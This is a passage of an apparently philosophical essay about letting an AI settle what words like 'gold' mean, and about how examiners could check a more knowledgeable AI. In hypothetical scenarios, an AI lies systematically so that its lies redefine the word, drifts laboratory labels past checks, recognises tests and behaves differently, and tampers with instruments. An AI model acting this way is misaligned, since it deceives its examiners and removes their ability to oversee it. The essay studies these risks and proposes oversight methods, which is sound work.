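One of their more encouraging results also no longer applies. They prove that under certain conditions, a capable enough AI with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest, so developers can encourage honesty by rewarding true answers. One condition is that the AI's answer must not change anything else that affects its score, but under deference the answer changes Y. Another is that the best way of answering must depend on what the world is like, but under deference every way of answering is best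 in every world. Truth and honesty normally coincide only if an AI is good at finding things out. If its reports fix the meaning of "gold", what it says about gold is true even when it is lying.

### Can the circle be harmless?

Defenders of the first position can object that no sensible person would let "gold" cover whatever an AI called gold. People should defer to an AI only because its use of the word follows a real kind. If that kind determines whether the AI uses the word correctly, a report that doesn't match it is false, and the examiner has something to check the report against.

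Putnam expected a similar answer to his model-theoretic argument, that causal connections fix what words refer to. He replied that this proposal was just more theory, whose words could be reinterpreted like any others. Lewis thinks this reply misunderstands what a constraint on reference is. On his view, an interpretation has to fit the actual causal connections, rather than make the sentence "causal connections fix reference" true. A truthfulness check should likewise test whether an AI's use of "gold" actually follows a natural kind. The AI's assurance that it does would be one more report, and would be true by definition if people also deferred to the AI about "natural kind".

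Bas van Fraassen's article, also called *Putnam's Paradox*, shows the difference this makes. He considers a theory whose only special word is "water" and which is true only if infinitely many things are water and infinitely many are not. Many interpretations make the theory true. But if every sample of water is a collection of molecules, and the world contains only finitely many such molecules, the theory is false whenever "water" refers to water. Reports about "gold" can be false for the same reason, as long as "gold" has to refer to gold.

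This removes the circularity in the case of the ten lies. The ten samples belong to the kind, so the AI's reports to the contrary count as errors. But the standard is now the kind itself. Replacing the AI with a better one would give people better evidence about each sample without changing the right answer. A defender who accepts this has moved to the second position.

A defender of deference can keep some authority for the AI by saying that its usage determines which kind a word refers to. Perhaps "gold" refers to whichever real kind best fits the AI's reports, so the AI can be wrong about particular samples. This resembles the metasemantic deference that Cappelen and Dever describe for the new word "gloobish".

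The 100 samples can test this proposal. As before, 12 of the 15 samples that only the AI called gold are gold. Suppose these 12 share an unusual structure, while the other gold samples, the 65 that both the AI and the chemists called gold, have the ordinary one. The kind could then include all 77 samples or only the 65. Suppose also that the two groupings are equally natural, so that only the AI's reports can decide between them.

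| What the AI does | Reports that don't fit all gold | Reports that don't fit ordinary gold | Kind selected | Lies that count as errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 3 | 15 | All gold | None told |
| Lies about 10 of the ordinary samples | 13 | 25 | All gold | All 10 |
| Lies about all 12 unusual samples | 15 | 3 | Ordinary gold | None of the 12 |

The numbers are invented, but the weakness doesn't depend on them. Scattered lies leave the selected kind unchanged and count as errors, but a systematic lie can fit a different kind better than the original one, which changes what "gold" refers to and makes the lie true. An AI with something to hide would therefore have more reason to misreport a whole class of samples than to lie about a few at random. If the word's history or human practice selected the kind instead, all 12 lies would count as errors, but the AI would no longer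 determine what "gold" means.

Lewis imagines a sceptic who demands an account of how words refer to anything, and then demands the same for every word in the account. The sceptic can never lose this exchange, but the account may still be correct, since "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". A theory of reference only needs to be correct, but an examiner also needs evidence that the AI's answers fit the kind, and she can't get it by asking the AI.

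If the AI alone can detect a natural kind, an examiner may know that every sample has a right answer but be unable to find out what it is. Laboratories that rely on a single measuring instrument have a similar problem, and they deal with it by testing the instrument on samples they already understand. The examiner can test the AI in the same way, using anchor samples and narrow questions in words that don't depend on the AI. But this won't work if the AI's labels have gradually entered the reference collections and textbooks she would use to settle the answers.

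## How deference lets an AI change the standard it is judged by

If people let an AI settle what "gold" means, it can do well on a truthfulness check either by describing metals correctly or by getting people to use the word in a way that makes its descriptions true. It can change how they use the word through updates to reference collections and textbooks, which take in new labels a few at a time. Each update can look like a routine correction.

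Suppose a refinery's AI reports that a bar of cheaper alloy is gold. As long as buyers use "gold" in its original sense, the report is false, and an assay would show that. Now suppose similar reports lead dealers, assayers and textbook writers to call the alloy gold too, until the word covers both metals. In the new sense, "this bar is gold" is true, and an assay no longer counts against the report, even though the bar hasn't changed and a buyer who wanted the original metal is no better off.

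Mislabelling doesn't always change what a word means. On the externalist view, a whole town can call a look-alike "gold" for centuries and be wrong every time. Mistaken usage does sometimes change a word's reference, as with "Madagascar", but this takes time, and it can be hard to say when the new usage became correct. If the AI's usage fixes the meaning of "gold", however, its first wrong label immediately changes what the word covers.

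### Two per cent at a time

Suppose a laboratory keeps 1,000 metal samples, each labelled "gold" or "not gold". In every round, the AI examines every sample and changes about 2 per cent of the labels. The chemists require its answers to agree with at least 95 per cent of the previous round's labels. Agreement is about 98 per cent, so the AI passes every time, and the chemists adopt its labels as the record for the next round.

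If the AI has a 2 per cent chance of relabelling each sample in each round, regardless of the sample's history, the expected share of samples it has never relabelled after n rounds is 0.98^n. The share that carry their original label is slightly higher, because a second change restores that label.

| Rounds | Agreement with previous round (per cent) | Never relabelled (per cent) | Same label as at the start (per cent) |
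|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| 5 | 98 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| 10 | 98 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| 20 | 98 | 66.8 | 72.1 |

After 20 successful checks, the AI has changed the label of about a third of the samples at least once. If it went on long enough, only about half the samples would carry their original label, the same share the chemists would get by tossing a coin for each one. Slower change only delays this. At 1 per cent a round, the AI would take about 40 rounds instead of 20 to change a third of the samples at least once.

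The changes add up because the chemists adopt them. If they had kept their first record, and the AI had made fresh random errors on 2 per cent of the samples in each round, its answers would still match that record on 98 per cent of the samples in round 20. Even while adopting the changes, the chemists could have spotted the drift early by comparing the AI's answers with their first record, since the match would have fallen to about 94 per cent by the third round.

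These figures don't show that the new labels are worse. If the original record contained many mistakes, the AI may have been correcting them. But a check against the previous round gives the same result whether the record is getting better or worse.

Real changes would probably not be random. An AI might count slightly less pure metal as gold in each round. Each round's new samples would closely resemble some that the chemists already called gold, so each step would seem reasonable, even if nobody would have accepted all 20 steps at once.

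### Drift that nobody intends

All of this can happen without the AI planning it. A sensor that slowly lost accuracy could have the same effect if the chemists adopted its readings. If developers then trained the next version of the AI on the updated record, it would learn the old errors as correct answers, and nothing would correct the labels.

Training can also favour labels that people will accept over labels that are right. Suppose developers test two versions of an AI on 100 samples and score each by how many of its labels match the chemists' record a month later. The first version disagrees with the original record on 2 samples, and the chemists reject both changes, so it scores 98. The second disagrees on 5, and the chemists adopt 4 of those changes, so it scores 99. The developers keep the second version, even though it disagreed with the original record more often, because the chemists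 adopted most of its changes.

Language models already have preferences that nobody seems to have chosen. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "intricate" far more often than people did. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) suggests that such habits may come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. If the raters' tastes differ from the users', the model's vocabulary will differ from the users' too. A preference for one way of drawing the boundary of a kind could arise in the same way.

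### When later usage settles what earlier words meant

So far, old statements have kept their old meanings. But the philosopher Henry Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, defends temporal externalism, the view that later usage can help determine what people mean by their words now.

In one of Jackman's examples, the only flying things on an isolated island are birds, which the islanders call "aves". If an islander called Edwin first sees a plane in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees a plane on the ground, he decides it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that not all flying things are aves. In both cases, Edwin believes he is using the word as he always has. Jackman accepts this, so whether "ave" always meant flying thing or bird depends on where Edwin happened to see his first plane.

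Jackman's other example is a real one, the name "Grant's zebra", which naturalists introduced around 1820 for a zebra from Kenya. A few years later they gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to a different-looking zebra from what is now Zimbabwe. They later found that the two interbreed and shade into each other near the Zambezi river. Jackman argues that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have applied "Grant's zebra" to the whole species. Kenyan zebras have striped feet and Zimbabwean ones don't. So someone who said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet said something true, but only because of the order in which naturalists later explored Africa.

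This doesn't require the future to cause anything in the past. Jackman compares it to a claim made in 1995 that Bill Clinton would be re-elected, which was true because of what happened in 1996. His main argument is that Kripke and Burge already let past speakers and other members of the community contribute to what a person means, so excluding future speakers would be arbitrary. A critic could answer that people learn words from past speakers and can't learn them from future ones. Jackman replies that later usage helps determine which linguistic practice a speaker was taking part in all along, but anyone who doubts his view is likely to doubt that too. He concedes that there may be no conclusive reason to prefer his view to the view that such words were indeterminate until later usage made them precise.

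Temporal externalism would give an AI more influence over its own results. Informed chemists could reasonably call the 15 samples with an unusual structure gold or not. The AI calls them gold, which on LaPorte's view is not yet true. If the AI keeps repeating the label until everyone uses it, Jackman could say that its first statement was true when it was made. An examiner who had refused to mark that statement correct would then have to change the mark, although nobody had learned anything new about the metal. The 2020 article *Relativism, metasemantics, and the future* goes further and argues that withdrawing an assertion can help determine what it meant. An AI that persuaded people to take back their statements about gold might then affect what those statements had meant.

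For Jackman, later usage can help settle what a word meant earlier only if the later meaning fits what people already believed and said about as well as any alternative. "Girl" once applied to boys too, and he doesn't think people who used it that way were wrong, because their usage had already ruled out the later meaning. He suggests that the meaning of "gold" may have been settled by 1750. If so, an AI could have more influence over the meaning of newer words, or over cases that nobody had considered. Haukioja's *Semantic Burden-Shifting and Temporal Externalism* (2019) also defends temporal externalism only for some natural kind terms.

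Jackman also thinks that if a community splits and the two groups develop a word in incompatible ways, neither group's new usage settles what the word meant before the split. So if some chemists kept using "gold" in their own way, the AI's followers might be unable to claim that the word had always meant what they now mean by it. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman applies his view only to changes that people make because of what they have learned, not to changes they make for practical reasons. People who adopted an AI's label because their software offered it by default would not be changing what anyone had meant before.

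### What chatbots have done to human vocabulary

People pick up words from AI systems. The best evidence is in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched unscripted podcasts, where speakers can't paste in text, for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. Their enlarged study covers 737,083 hours of conversation and runs to April 2026. For each word, they combined other words with a similar history to estimate how often people would have used it if ChatGPT had not appeared in November 2022.

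In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" was about 44 per cent above this estimate 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95 per cent confidence interval: 22 to 63 per cent). The increase was around 30 per cent in education and business podcasts, though the education result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Use of the word fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common.

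"Delve" later became less common than expected, 15 per cent below the estimate in science and technology. By then, the press had made it famous as a sign of AI writing, and newer models had largely stopped using it. Other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed above their estimates.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two similar words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of other tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

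Because the word each person saw was chosen at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the chatbot caused the difference. But it shows an effect that lasted minutes, while the podcast data cover years and don't identify who had used ChatGPT. ChatGPT may also have affected the comparison words. The podcasts were all in English, and their hosts and guests are not typical speakers.

Anderson and colleagues found a weaker pattern in 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common after 2022, but only 5 of those increases were statistically significant on their own. "Crucial" and "realm" became significantly less common. The 20 words became more common as a group, while their synonyms showed no clear trend. The researchers leave open whether AI caused the change or it would have happened anyway.

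Changes in writing are larger but harder to interpret, because a model may have written the text. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 talks. Words such as "significant" were becoming more common in both abstracts and speech, though the effect on speech was only beginning to appear. In the full texts of biomedical papers, *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" was the most frequent of the words associated with language models. The paper suggests that many researchers may keep the word when it appears in a model's output because it sounds normal in a paper.

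The pattern also appears in languages other than English. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words associated with AI became significantly more common in news writing, while matched comparison words did not. The change was smaller than the one researchers have reported for scientific English.

### Preferring a word and applying it differently

All these results concern how often people choose a word. A participant who says "mug" because the chatbot did is describing the same object someone else would call a cup. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025), a study of essays from an online course, contains a clearer case. After ChatGPT's release, students used "recommendation system" four times as often as before and "recommender system" 15% as often, though both terms mean software that suggests things such as films or products. The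 study could not establish whether language models caused the switch.

A change in what a word applies to is different. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2026) explains semantic change with the English word "board", which once meant a table, then the people sitting around it, and then a governing body. The equivalent for "gold" would be people accepting metal they used to reject, or rejecting metal they used to accept.

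The closest researchers have come to measuring this is studying which words appear near each other. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) compares 37,760 papers on language technology from before and after ChatGPT's release. About 13 per cent of the words found in both periods became significantly more or less frequent. Judging by the words near them, those that became more common also tended to appear in more varied contexts, but the correlation was weak (−0.26 between change in frequency and change in how tightly a word's neighbours cluster). *DHPLT* (2026) provides web text in many languages for such studies, divided into periods, the latest of which begins in 2024. In the English texts, "AI" acquires neighbours such as "ChatGPT" and "generative AI" only in that latest period.

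The contexts in which a word appears can change while the word still applies to the same things. If people wrote more about the use of gold in electronics, "gold" would appear near different words but still refer to the same metal. A word can also refer to different things in the same contexts, as in Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. A computer that compared books written on the two planets in 1750 would find "water" in the same contexts, though the word referred to a different liquid on each planet. Comparing contexts would also miss the change if "gold" came to cover a look-alike that people discussed in the same way.

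To measure a change in how people apply a term, researchers would have to compare how people sorted the same borderline objects before and after using an AI. None of these studies did that. So there is good evidence that AI systems affect which words people choose, but no evidence yet that they have changed what a kind term applies to.

### From word choice to meaning

In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) propose that one kind of change might lead to the other through a process they call recursive semantic normalization. Models learn patterns from human writing and produce new wording. People and institutions adopt some of it, and it becomes part of the language that later speakers, and sometimes later models, learn from. On this account, models have no authority over meaning, and their wording becomes a norm only when people expect it, correct one another to match it, or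 write it into textbooks and style guides.

The theory compares the language people actually use with the language they would have used if they had adopted nothing from the models. Small changes can add up over many periods even if nobody notices them in any one period, as happens with the 1,000 samples. People who rely on the same few models also tend to move in the same direction, so two laboratories that compared their labels might find reassuring agreement after both had drifted. Sources also become harder to trace. If a chemist repeats a label she got from an AI, her colleagues will treat it as her own judgment, which Liapis and Panagopoulos call "provenance laundering".

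They report no data of their own, but they grade other researchers' evidence for each depth of change. They consider the evidence substantial for changes in word frequency and emerging for changes in stock phrases and the structure of texts. The evidence on how people frame arguments comes from single-session experiments. For definitions, distinctions and the inferences people draw, their entry is "None yet; hypothesis". Their claims about accumulation and shared drift follow from how they set up the theory, and nobody has tested those claims for changes in meaning. They accept that the process would be real but shallow if heavy use of AI changed only vocabulary.

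The decline in the use of "delve" shows that people can drop a word once they learn to associate it with AI. They would find it harder to resist a change in what "gold" covers, because the word looks and sounds the same whichever metals it applies to.

### Imposing a concept on others

Conceptual domination, as Shields (2021) describes it in *Conceptual Domination*, occurs when speakers use the authority of institutions to impose a view of a concept because it serves interests that are unrelated to inquiry or obstruct it. Shields thinks philosophers are too generous when they assume, as they often do, that people who deliberately try to change a concept are looking for the best one.

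One of Shields's examples is a 2017 bill in the US Congress about pyramid schemes, in which participants can recover their money only by recruiting others. Consumer advocates say that many multi-level marketing companies, which sell through networks of unsalaried distributors, are pyramid schemes in disguise. Courts had treated sales to people outside the network as an important sign that a company was legitimate. The bill seemed consistent with this, because it required companies to base pay mainly on sales to "ultimate users" instead of recruitment. But it also counted a company's own distributors as ultimate users, so a company with no outside customers could avoid being defined as a pyramid scheme. Industry lobbyists had helped draft the bill, while its supporters said it would make pyramid schemes easier to identify.

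An AI could contribute to something similar if metal exchanges enforced its labels, much as the Supreme Court's authority settled the tariff on tomatoes in Engelhardt's example. It is less clear that the AI itself would be dominating anyone, because Shields's definition requires a speaker with an aim, and a faulty sensor has none. The speaker doesn't have to recognise the aim, though. Shields holds that people can sincerely believe they are seeking the best concept and be wrong about their motives, so an AI's assurance that it only wants to describe metals accurately would not show that it has no other aim. If training has made an AI good at getting its labels accepted, it is a borderline case, since it may behave like a dominator without wanting anything. For now, the definition fits companies and exchanges better than the AI systems they use.

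For Shields, the signs of domination include very poor reasoning, the use of authority to avoid scrutiny, and a refusal to engage with qualified critics. A single conversation rarely provides enough evidence. An AI may be easier to examine for these signs than a lobbyist, because an examiner can present it with the same objection thousands of times in different settings and see how it responds.

According to Shields, domination involves excluding peers from a decision about a concept, so cell biologists can decide how to understand cell death without consulting people who know nothing about cells. But what "gold" should cover depends partly on what people want the word for, and jewellers, chemists and ring buyers can all help answer that question. An AI would therefore not be free to ignore them, even if it knew so much more about metals than any chemist that it seemed to have no human peers.

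### Teaching and manipulation

Human experts also change how people use words, and most people see nothing sinister in this. Chemists taught the public to count every isotope of lead as the same element, and astronomers taught schoolchildren to count eight planets. So an AI would not be manipulating people merely by changing how they use words.

Good intentions don't make the difference either. Kitsik (2022), in *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering*, describes people who try to improve how others reason by shaping their concepts without consulting them, instead of openly persuading, informing or educating them. Someone might benefit from this without being taught anything. Better candidates are whether the speaker is open about the change, whether people can check the reasons for it, and whether the speaker gains by it.

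| Case | Open about the change? | Reasons people can check? | Gain to the speaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomers' vote on Pluto | Yes | Yes | Little |
| Pyramid scheme bill | Only in part | Yes, with effort | Yes, for the industry |
| Chatbot that says "mug" | No | None given | None |
| AI that relabels 2 per cent of samples a round | Only the new labels | None given | Possibly a better score in training |

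Whether the AI gains from a change is the weakest of these tests. An assayer who charges for exposing fake gold profits from being right, and a faulty sensor misleads people without gaining anything. It is also unclear what counts as a gain for an AI, though a higher training score or profits for its developer might. Even so, a gain is a good reason to examine a proposed change more closely.

Openness matters more, because people can't refuse a change they don't know about. Publishing the new labels is not enough if the AI presents a choice as a correction. It can correct the chemists about the 5 plated samples, but when it calls the 15 unusual ones gold, it is proposing a way to use the word, and it should say so. Even then, people may not understand what they are agreeing to. Anyone could read the pyramid scheme bill and still overlook what its definition of "ultimate user" allowed.

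Reasons people can check are the best protection, since chemists can cut open a plated sample without knowing anything about the AI's motives. For the 15 unusual samples, the reasons would have to cover people's purposes as well as the metal, such as whether the samples can be worked and traded like other gold. Checkable reasons can still mislead if the speaker leaves some out. Shields describes a 2002 US Justice Department memo that defined torture narrowly enough to permit waterboarding. The law professor David Luban told Congress that the memo omitted a case in which an appeal court upheld the convictions of law enforcement officers for using the same technique. Readers could have checked every case the memo cited and still missed the most relevant one.

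An AI may someday have good reasons for grouping substances differently that no chemist can follow. People would have to take those reasons on trust, so the AI could not teach them to use "gold" differently in the way that chemists taught them about isotopes. It could still tell them that it had found a different grouping and suggest a new word for it, such as "gloobish", which would leave the meaning of "gold" unchanged.

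## Checking an AI that knows more than its examiners

A chemist who buys a new spectrometer first tries it on metals she knows. If it identifies those correctly, she starts to rely on it for metals she can't identify herself. The spectrometer detects things she can't see, but she never has to let it decide what "gold" means. Examiners can test an AI in much the same way, but the AI may recognise a test and behave differently during it, and it may sort metals by features that nobody has a word for.

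### Choosing anchor samples

The metals that the chemist already knows can serve as anchor samples. How many she needs depends on how rare the AI's errors are. If it mislabels a share e of all samples, the chance that it labels n randomly chosen anchors correctly is

(1 − e)^n

An AI that mislabels 2 per cent of samples has a 36 per cent chance of labelling 50 anchors correctly, and a 5 per cent chance of labelling 150 correctly.

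The formula assumes that the AI treats anchors like any other sample. An AI that could recognise anchors might be honest about them and lie about the rest, so examiners should mix them, unmarked, with the other samples. They should also keep the anchors' labels out of the AI's training data, since the AI could otherwise repeat them without examining any metal.

The anchors may be wrong. In the example of the 100 metal samples, the chemists had called 5 gold-plated samples gold. If people also use the anchors for training, such mistakes favour a system that copies people. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest system needed 10,000 examples to learn its task, the error rate in training would have to be well below one in 10,000. They suggest penalising an answer only if a person is confident that another answer is better, and rechecking the few examples that have an unusually large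 influence on what the system learns.

They also suggest training a second AI to point out how a human answer might be wrong. People needn't defer to this AI when they can check its objections themselves. If it flags a sample as possibly plated, the chemist can cut the sample open and label it according to what she finds inside.

Anyone who denies that the AI fixes meaning can use anchor samples to check it. If the AI only supplies evidence, an anchor is a specimen of a metal, and "gold" covers whatever else is the same metal. If human usage is the standard, an anchor is an example of what people call gold. An examiner would mark the AI's answers about the anchors the same way on either view, but might mark its answer differently for a sample that resembles the anchors in only some ways.

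### From easy samples to hard ones

People can use as anchors only samples they can classify, so such a test covers the easy cases. An AI that merely predicted what chemists would say could pass it, as the human simulator does in the vault example.

Examiners might try to extend the anchors in small steps. Suppose they had a method that turned a set of correctly labelled samples into a classifier. The classifier might miss some gold, but it would never call a sample gold when it wasn't, and it would recognise at least one gold sample outside the original set. The examiners could add that sample to the anchors and run the method again. If this worked every time, a small collection of easy samples would eventually be enough to classify every sample of gold.

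That seems too good to be true, because applying a word to unfamiliar cases often depends on what people want the word for, and the labels on easy samples contain little information about that. If a dog were turned into its exact mirror image, molecule by molecule, it would look healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer use ordinary food. A diamond that went through the same geometrical change would be as good as before. The ordinary examples from which an AI learned "healthy" and "diamond" would include neither case. To determine that the change matters for the dog but not for the diamond, the AI would need information about what people care about in each.

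This argument gives reason for doubt, but nobody has turned it into a proof that such a method is impossible. It is stronger for "healthy" than for natural kind terms. If "diamond" refers to a crystal form of carbon, the mirror image is a diamond because of the nature of the crystal, whatever its owner wants. The argument applies more strongly to "jade" and "ruby", because people's interests helped determine which stones those words cover.

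A method that could return "unclear" would avoid some of the difficulty. Many questions have a definite answer that people can't find, such as whether a thief has swapped a diamond for glass, and the method could answer those and return "unclear" for the strange cases. But it would then have to detect which cases were strange, and no single measure of strangeness would work, because a change that doesn't affect whether one word applies can stop another from applying. The examiners could make that decision themselves by listing, for each word, the kinds of difference that require a person to look at the sample.

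Real methods also make mistakes, and errors accumulate when each step builds on the last. If each extension has a 1 per cent chance of admitting a sample that isn't gold, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one of 50 extensions will admit one. Examiners can limit the damage by recording which anchors people classified directly and which were added later, so that they can discard everything that depended on a bad anchor.

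### Predictions that instruments can test

An examiner can also test the AI without using the disputed word. She can ask what a sample will weigh under water, at what temperature it will melt, and whether nitric acid will dissolve it, instead of asking whether it is gold. She writes down the predictions, then checks them by experiment. She can do this without knowing what "gold" covers in a borderline case.

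In 1871, the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the properties of an undiscovered element, including a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran discovered gallium and measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified it, measured again and got 5.9. Although Mendeleev had never seen gallium, he knew more about its density than its discoverer did, and weighing a purer sample was enough to show that he was right.

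An AI could earn trust by making predictions that people can test. Suppose it attributes a shared, unusual structure to the 15 samples that only it classifies as gold, and uses that structure to predict how each will conduct electricity. If its predictions are much more accurate than the chemists', it has probably found a real difference between metals. For the enzyme system that Anthropic announced in September 2026, biologists could similarly ask an AI to predict which molecules the enzymes will copy or cut, and test the predictions before anyone decides whether the system belongs with CRISPR.

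Instrument tests suit the view that AI systems supply evidence, but they can't show what a word covers. A test may also fail to separate two kinds. Forgers have hidden tungsten inside gold bars because the two metals have almost the same density, so weighing such a bar is little help in detecting the fraud. An ultrasound test exposes it because sound travels much faster through tungsten. An examiner has to choose tests that would give different results for the likely alternatives, which is difficult if only the AI knows what those alternatives are.

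An AI could predict every reading correctly and still label things dishonestly, for example by calling a bar "gold" after classifying it as something else. If the AI controlled the laboratory, it might also make its predictions come true by interfering with the instruments. Christiano and colleagues consider adding more sensors that watch one another. They think this is sensible but don't want to depend on it, because it may fail against a sufficiently capable system and because they think a world in which people need ever more sensors to guard against their own AI is unnecessarily dangerous.

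### Asking only narrow questions

In an appendix to their report, Christiano and colleagues describe "narrow elicitation." People ask an AI only questions that they already understand and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what was happening. The AI doesn't have to explain new concepts or decide borderline cases.

One of their examples is an AI that represents the world as constantly changing physical fields. A person asks it whether the chair in front of her is the one she sat on a minute ago. The AI may have no category of lasting objects, but it should say yes, since to her the chair looks the same because it stayed in place. That explanation would be plainly wrong if someone had secretly replaced the chair with an identical one.

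Christiano and colleagues apply the same idea to an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate. If the AI assembled the fruit from atoms, people might disagree about whether to call it a strawberry. They would leave that question alone and ask where the object came from. If someone picked it from a plant, they would ask where the plant came from, and keep tracing its origins back until they reached a plant that grew before the AI had done anything unusual.

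An examiner can ask an AI whether anyone has replaced a metal bar since an assayer tested it, or whether a refiner made the bar by melting two anchor samples together. If a refiner did, the bar is gold whatever the AI calls it. Her questions use "gold" only for the anchor samples, and the bar's history connects it to them.

The method does not help with the 15 unusual samples, because it sets borderline cases aside. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough for deploying powerful AI safely. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to become wiser, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves. A laboratory could likewise leave the samples unlabelled for years, though a court or a customs office might need an answer sooner. This approach fits the second and third positions, because the AI reports facts and people still decide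 how to use the word.

If the questions are narrow, a false answer would be clearly false, but the AI could still give one. Narrow questions also miss slow changes in people's own judgment. Christiano and colleagues accept that an AI could influence people in ways that people would mistake for chance, and that narrow elicitation can't distinguish "noise in the environment" from a clever plan that people don't understand. An AI might gradually change how chemists use "gold" while answering every narrow question correctly.

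### Comparing separately trained systems

If two AI systems learned about metals separately, an examiner can compare their answers. She can see where the systems disagree without knowing which samples are gold, and then check those samples more closely. Agreement is harder to interpret, because its value depends on whether the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each system mislabels a share e of the samples, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 if the errors are independent to 1 if they are identical. The share of samples that both get wrong is

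e² + r × e × (1 − e)

The table shows what this implies if each system mislabels 5 per cent of samples.

| Correlation between errors | Samples on which they agree (per cent) | Agreed labels that are wrong (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 95.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 5.0 |

As the correlation between their errors rises, the systems agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. When their errors are identical, the second system adds no evidence. An examiner who saw only the agreement rate might think the last pair was the most reliable.

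Systems that learned from the same text are likely to share errors, because a mistake in a widely copied reference work would reach all of them. They can also share quirks that no human taught them on purpose. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Google's language model Gemma an invented word that called for one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" then cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini, another Google model that had never learned the invented word, from 37 sentences to 4.

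Few people would offer "lack" as a word for brevity, though they might guess that "a lack answer" leaves something out, so the effect may not be entirely alien. An examiner who compared Gemma with Gemini could easily mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, provides a better comparison because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from its network. Since AlphaZero didn't copy these concepts from people, they probably reflect something about chess itself. Still, people invented chess, and AlphaZero plays by their rules with the same aim of winning. A system that learned only from measurements of metals would share neither rules nor aims with chemists.

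Comparison suits the second position, because it treats each system as a witness. It leaves the word undecided, though, however many systems agree.

### A new word for the AI's category

When an AI finds a category that no existing word fits, people can give it a new name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that researchers should do this routinely. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a neural network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would mark the word with an M for "machine", as a reminder that the network's category may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. Similarly, chemists would call the AI's 80 samples "gold-M" instead of "gloobish".

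Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can often describe a category in words they already have, but the description may be too long to use. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". They also doubt that larger models will come to share our categories. Systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap, they argue, because those systems will do things that people don't yet know how to do.

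Their method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the researchers adjust only the new word's list, using pairs of answers, one that fits the intended meaning and one that doesn't. The rest of the model is unchanged, so it behaves exactly as it did before if nobody uses the new word.

To capture one of Gemma's own categories, the researchers had the model answer each of a set of questions several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word, "good-M", on the best- and worst-scoring answers. Gemma gave its answers an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good-M" answers, and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good-M" ones. When asked for an "extremely not good-M" tiramisu recipe, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients.

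Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim used Gemma's scores both to define "good-M" and to test it, so the experiment is slightly circular. This does no harm, because the word is new and is meant only to capture what Gemma favours. If they had called the category "good", readers might have concluded that the answers really were good. They admit that new words don't solve the problem of knowing whether an explanation reflects a model's concepts, and they count a word as successful if people can do something useful with it.

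The method also works for teaching human concepts to machines. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it usually said 5 or 7. Even after 100 guesses, its chance of having found a randomly chosen number was only about 20 per cent, while random guessing would reach 69 per cent after ten. A new word trained on examples of varied answers made Gemma's guesses much more diverse. Defenders of human usage could similarly use anchor samples to train a word, "gold-H", for the human category. They would still be uncertain how the model would apply the word to samples unlike the anchors.

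### Can a model explain its own category?

A new name is more useful if people can find out what it means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked Gemma to describe the words it had learned, and tested each description by using it in a request in place of the word. They trained words for seven types of answer on 2,100 examples each and tried them on 100 new questions.

They measured how far each word or description moved Gemma from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. For instance, Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A description that reduced its answers to about 22 sentences would have closed half the gap. The table shows the percentage of the gap closed for five of the seven types. A figure above 100 means the effect was stronger than in the training examples.

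| Type of answer | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 17 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 13 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 2 |
| Long | 36 | 39 | −1 |
| Average of all seven types | 92 | 83 | 25 |

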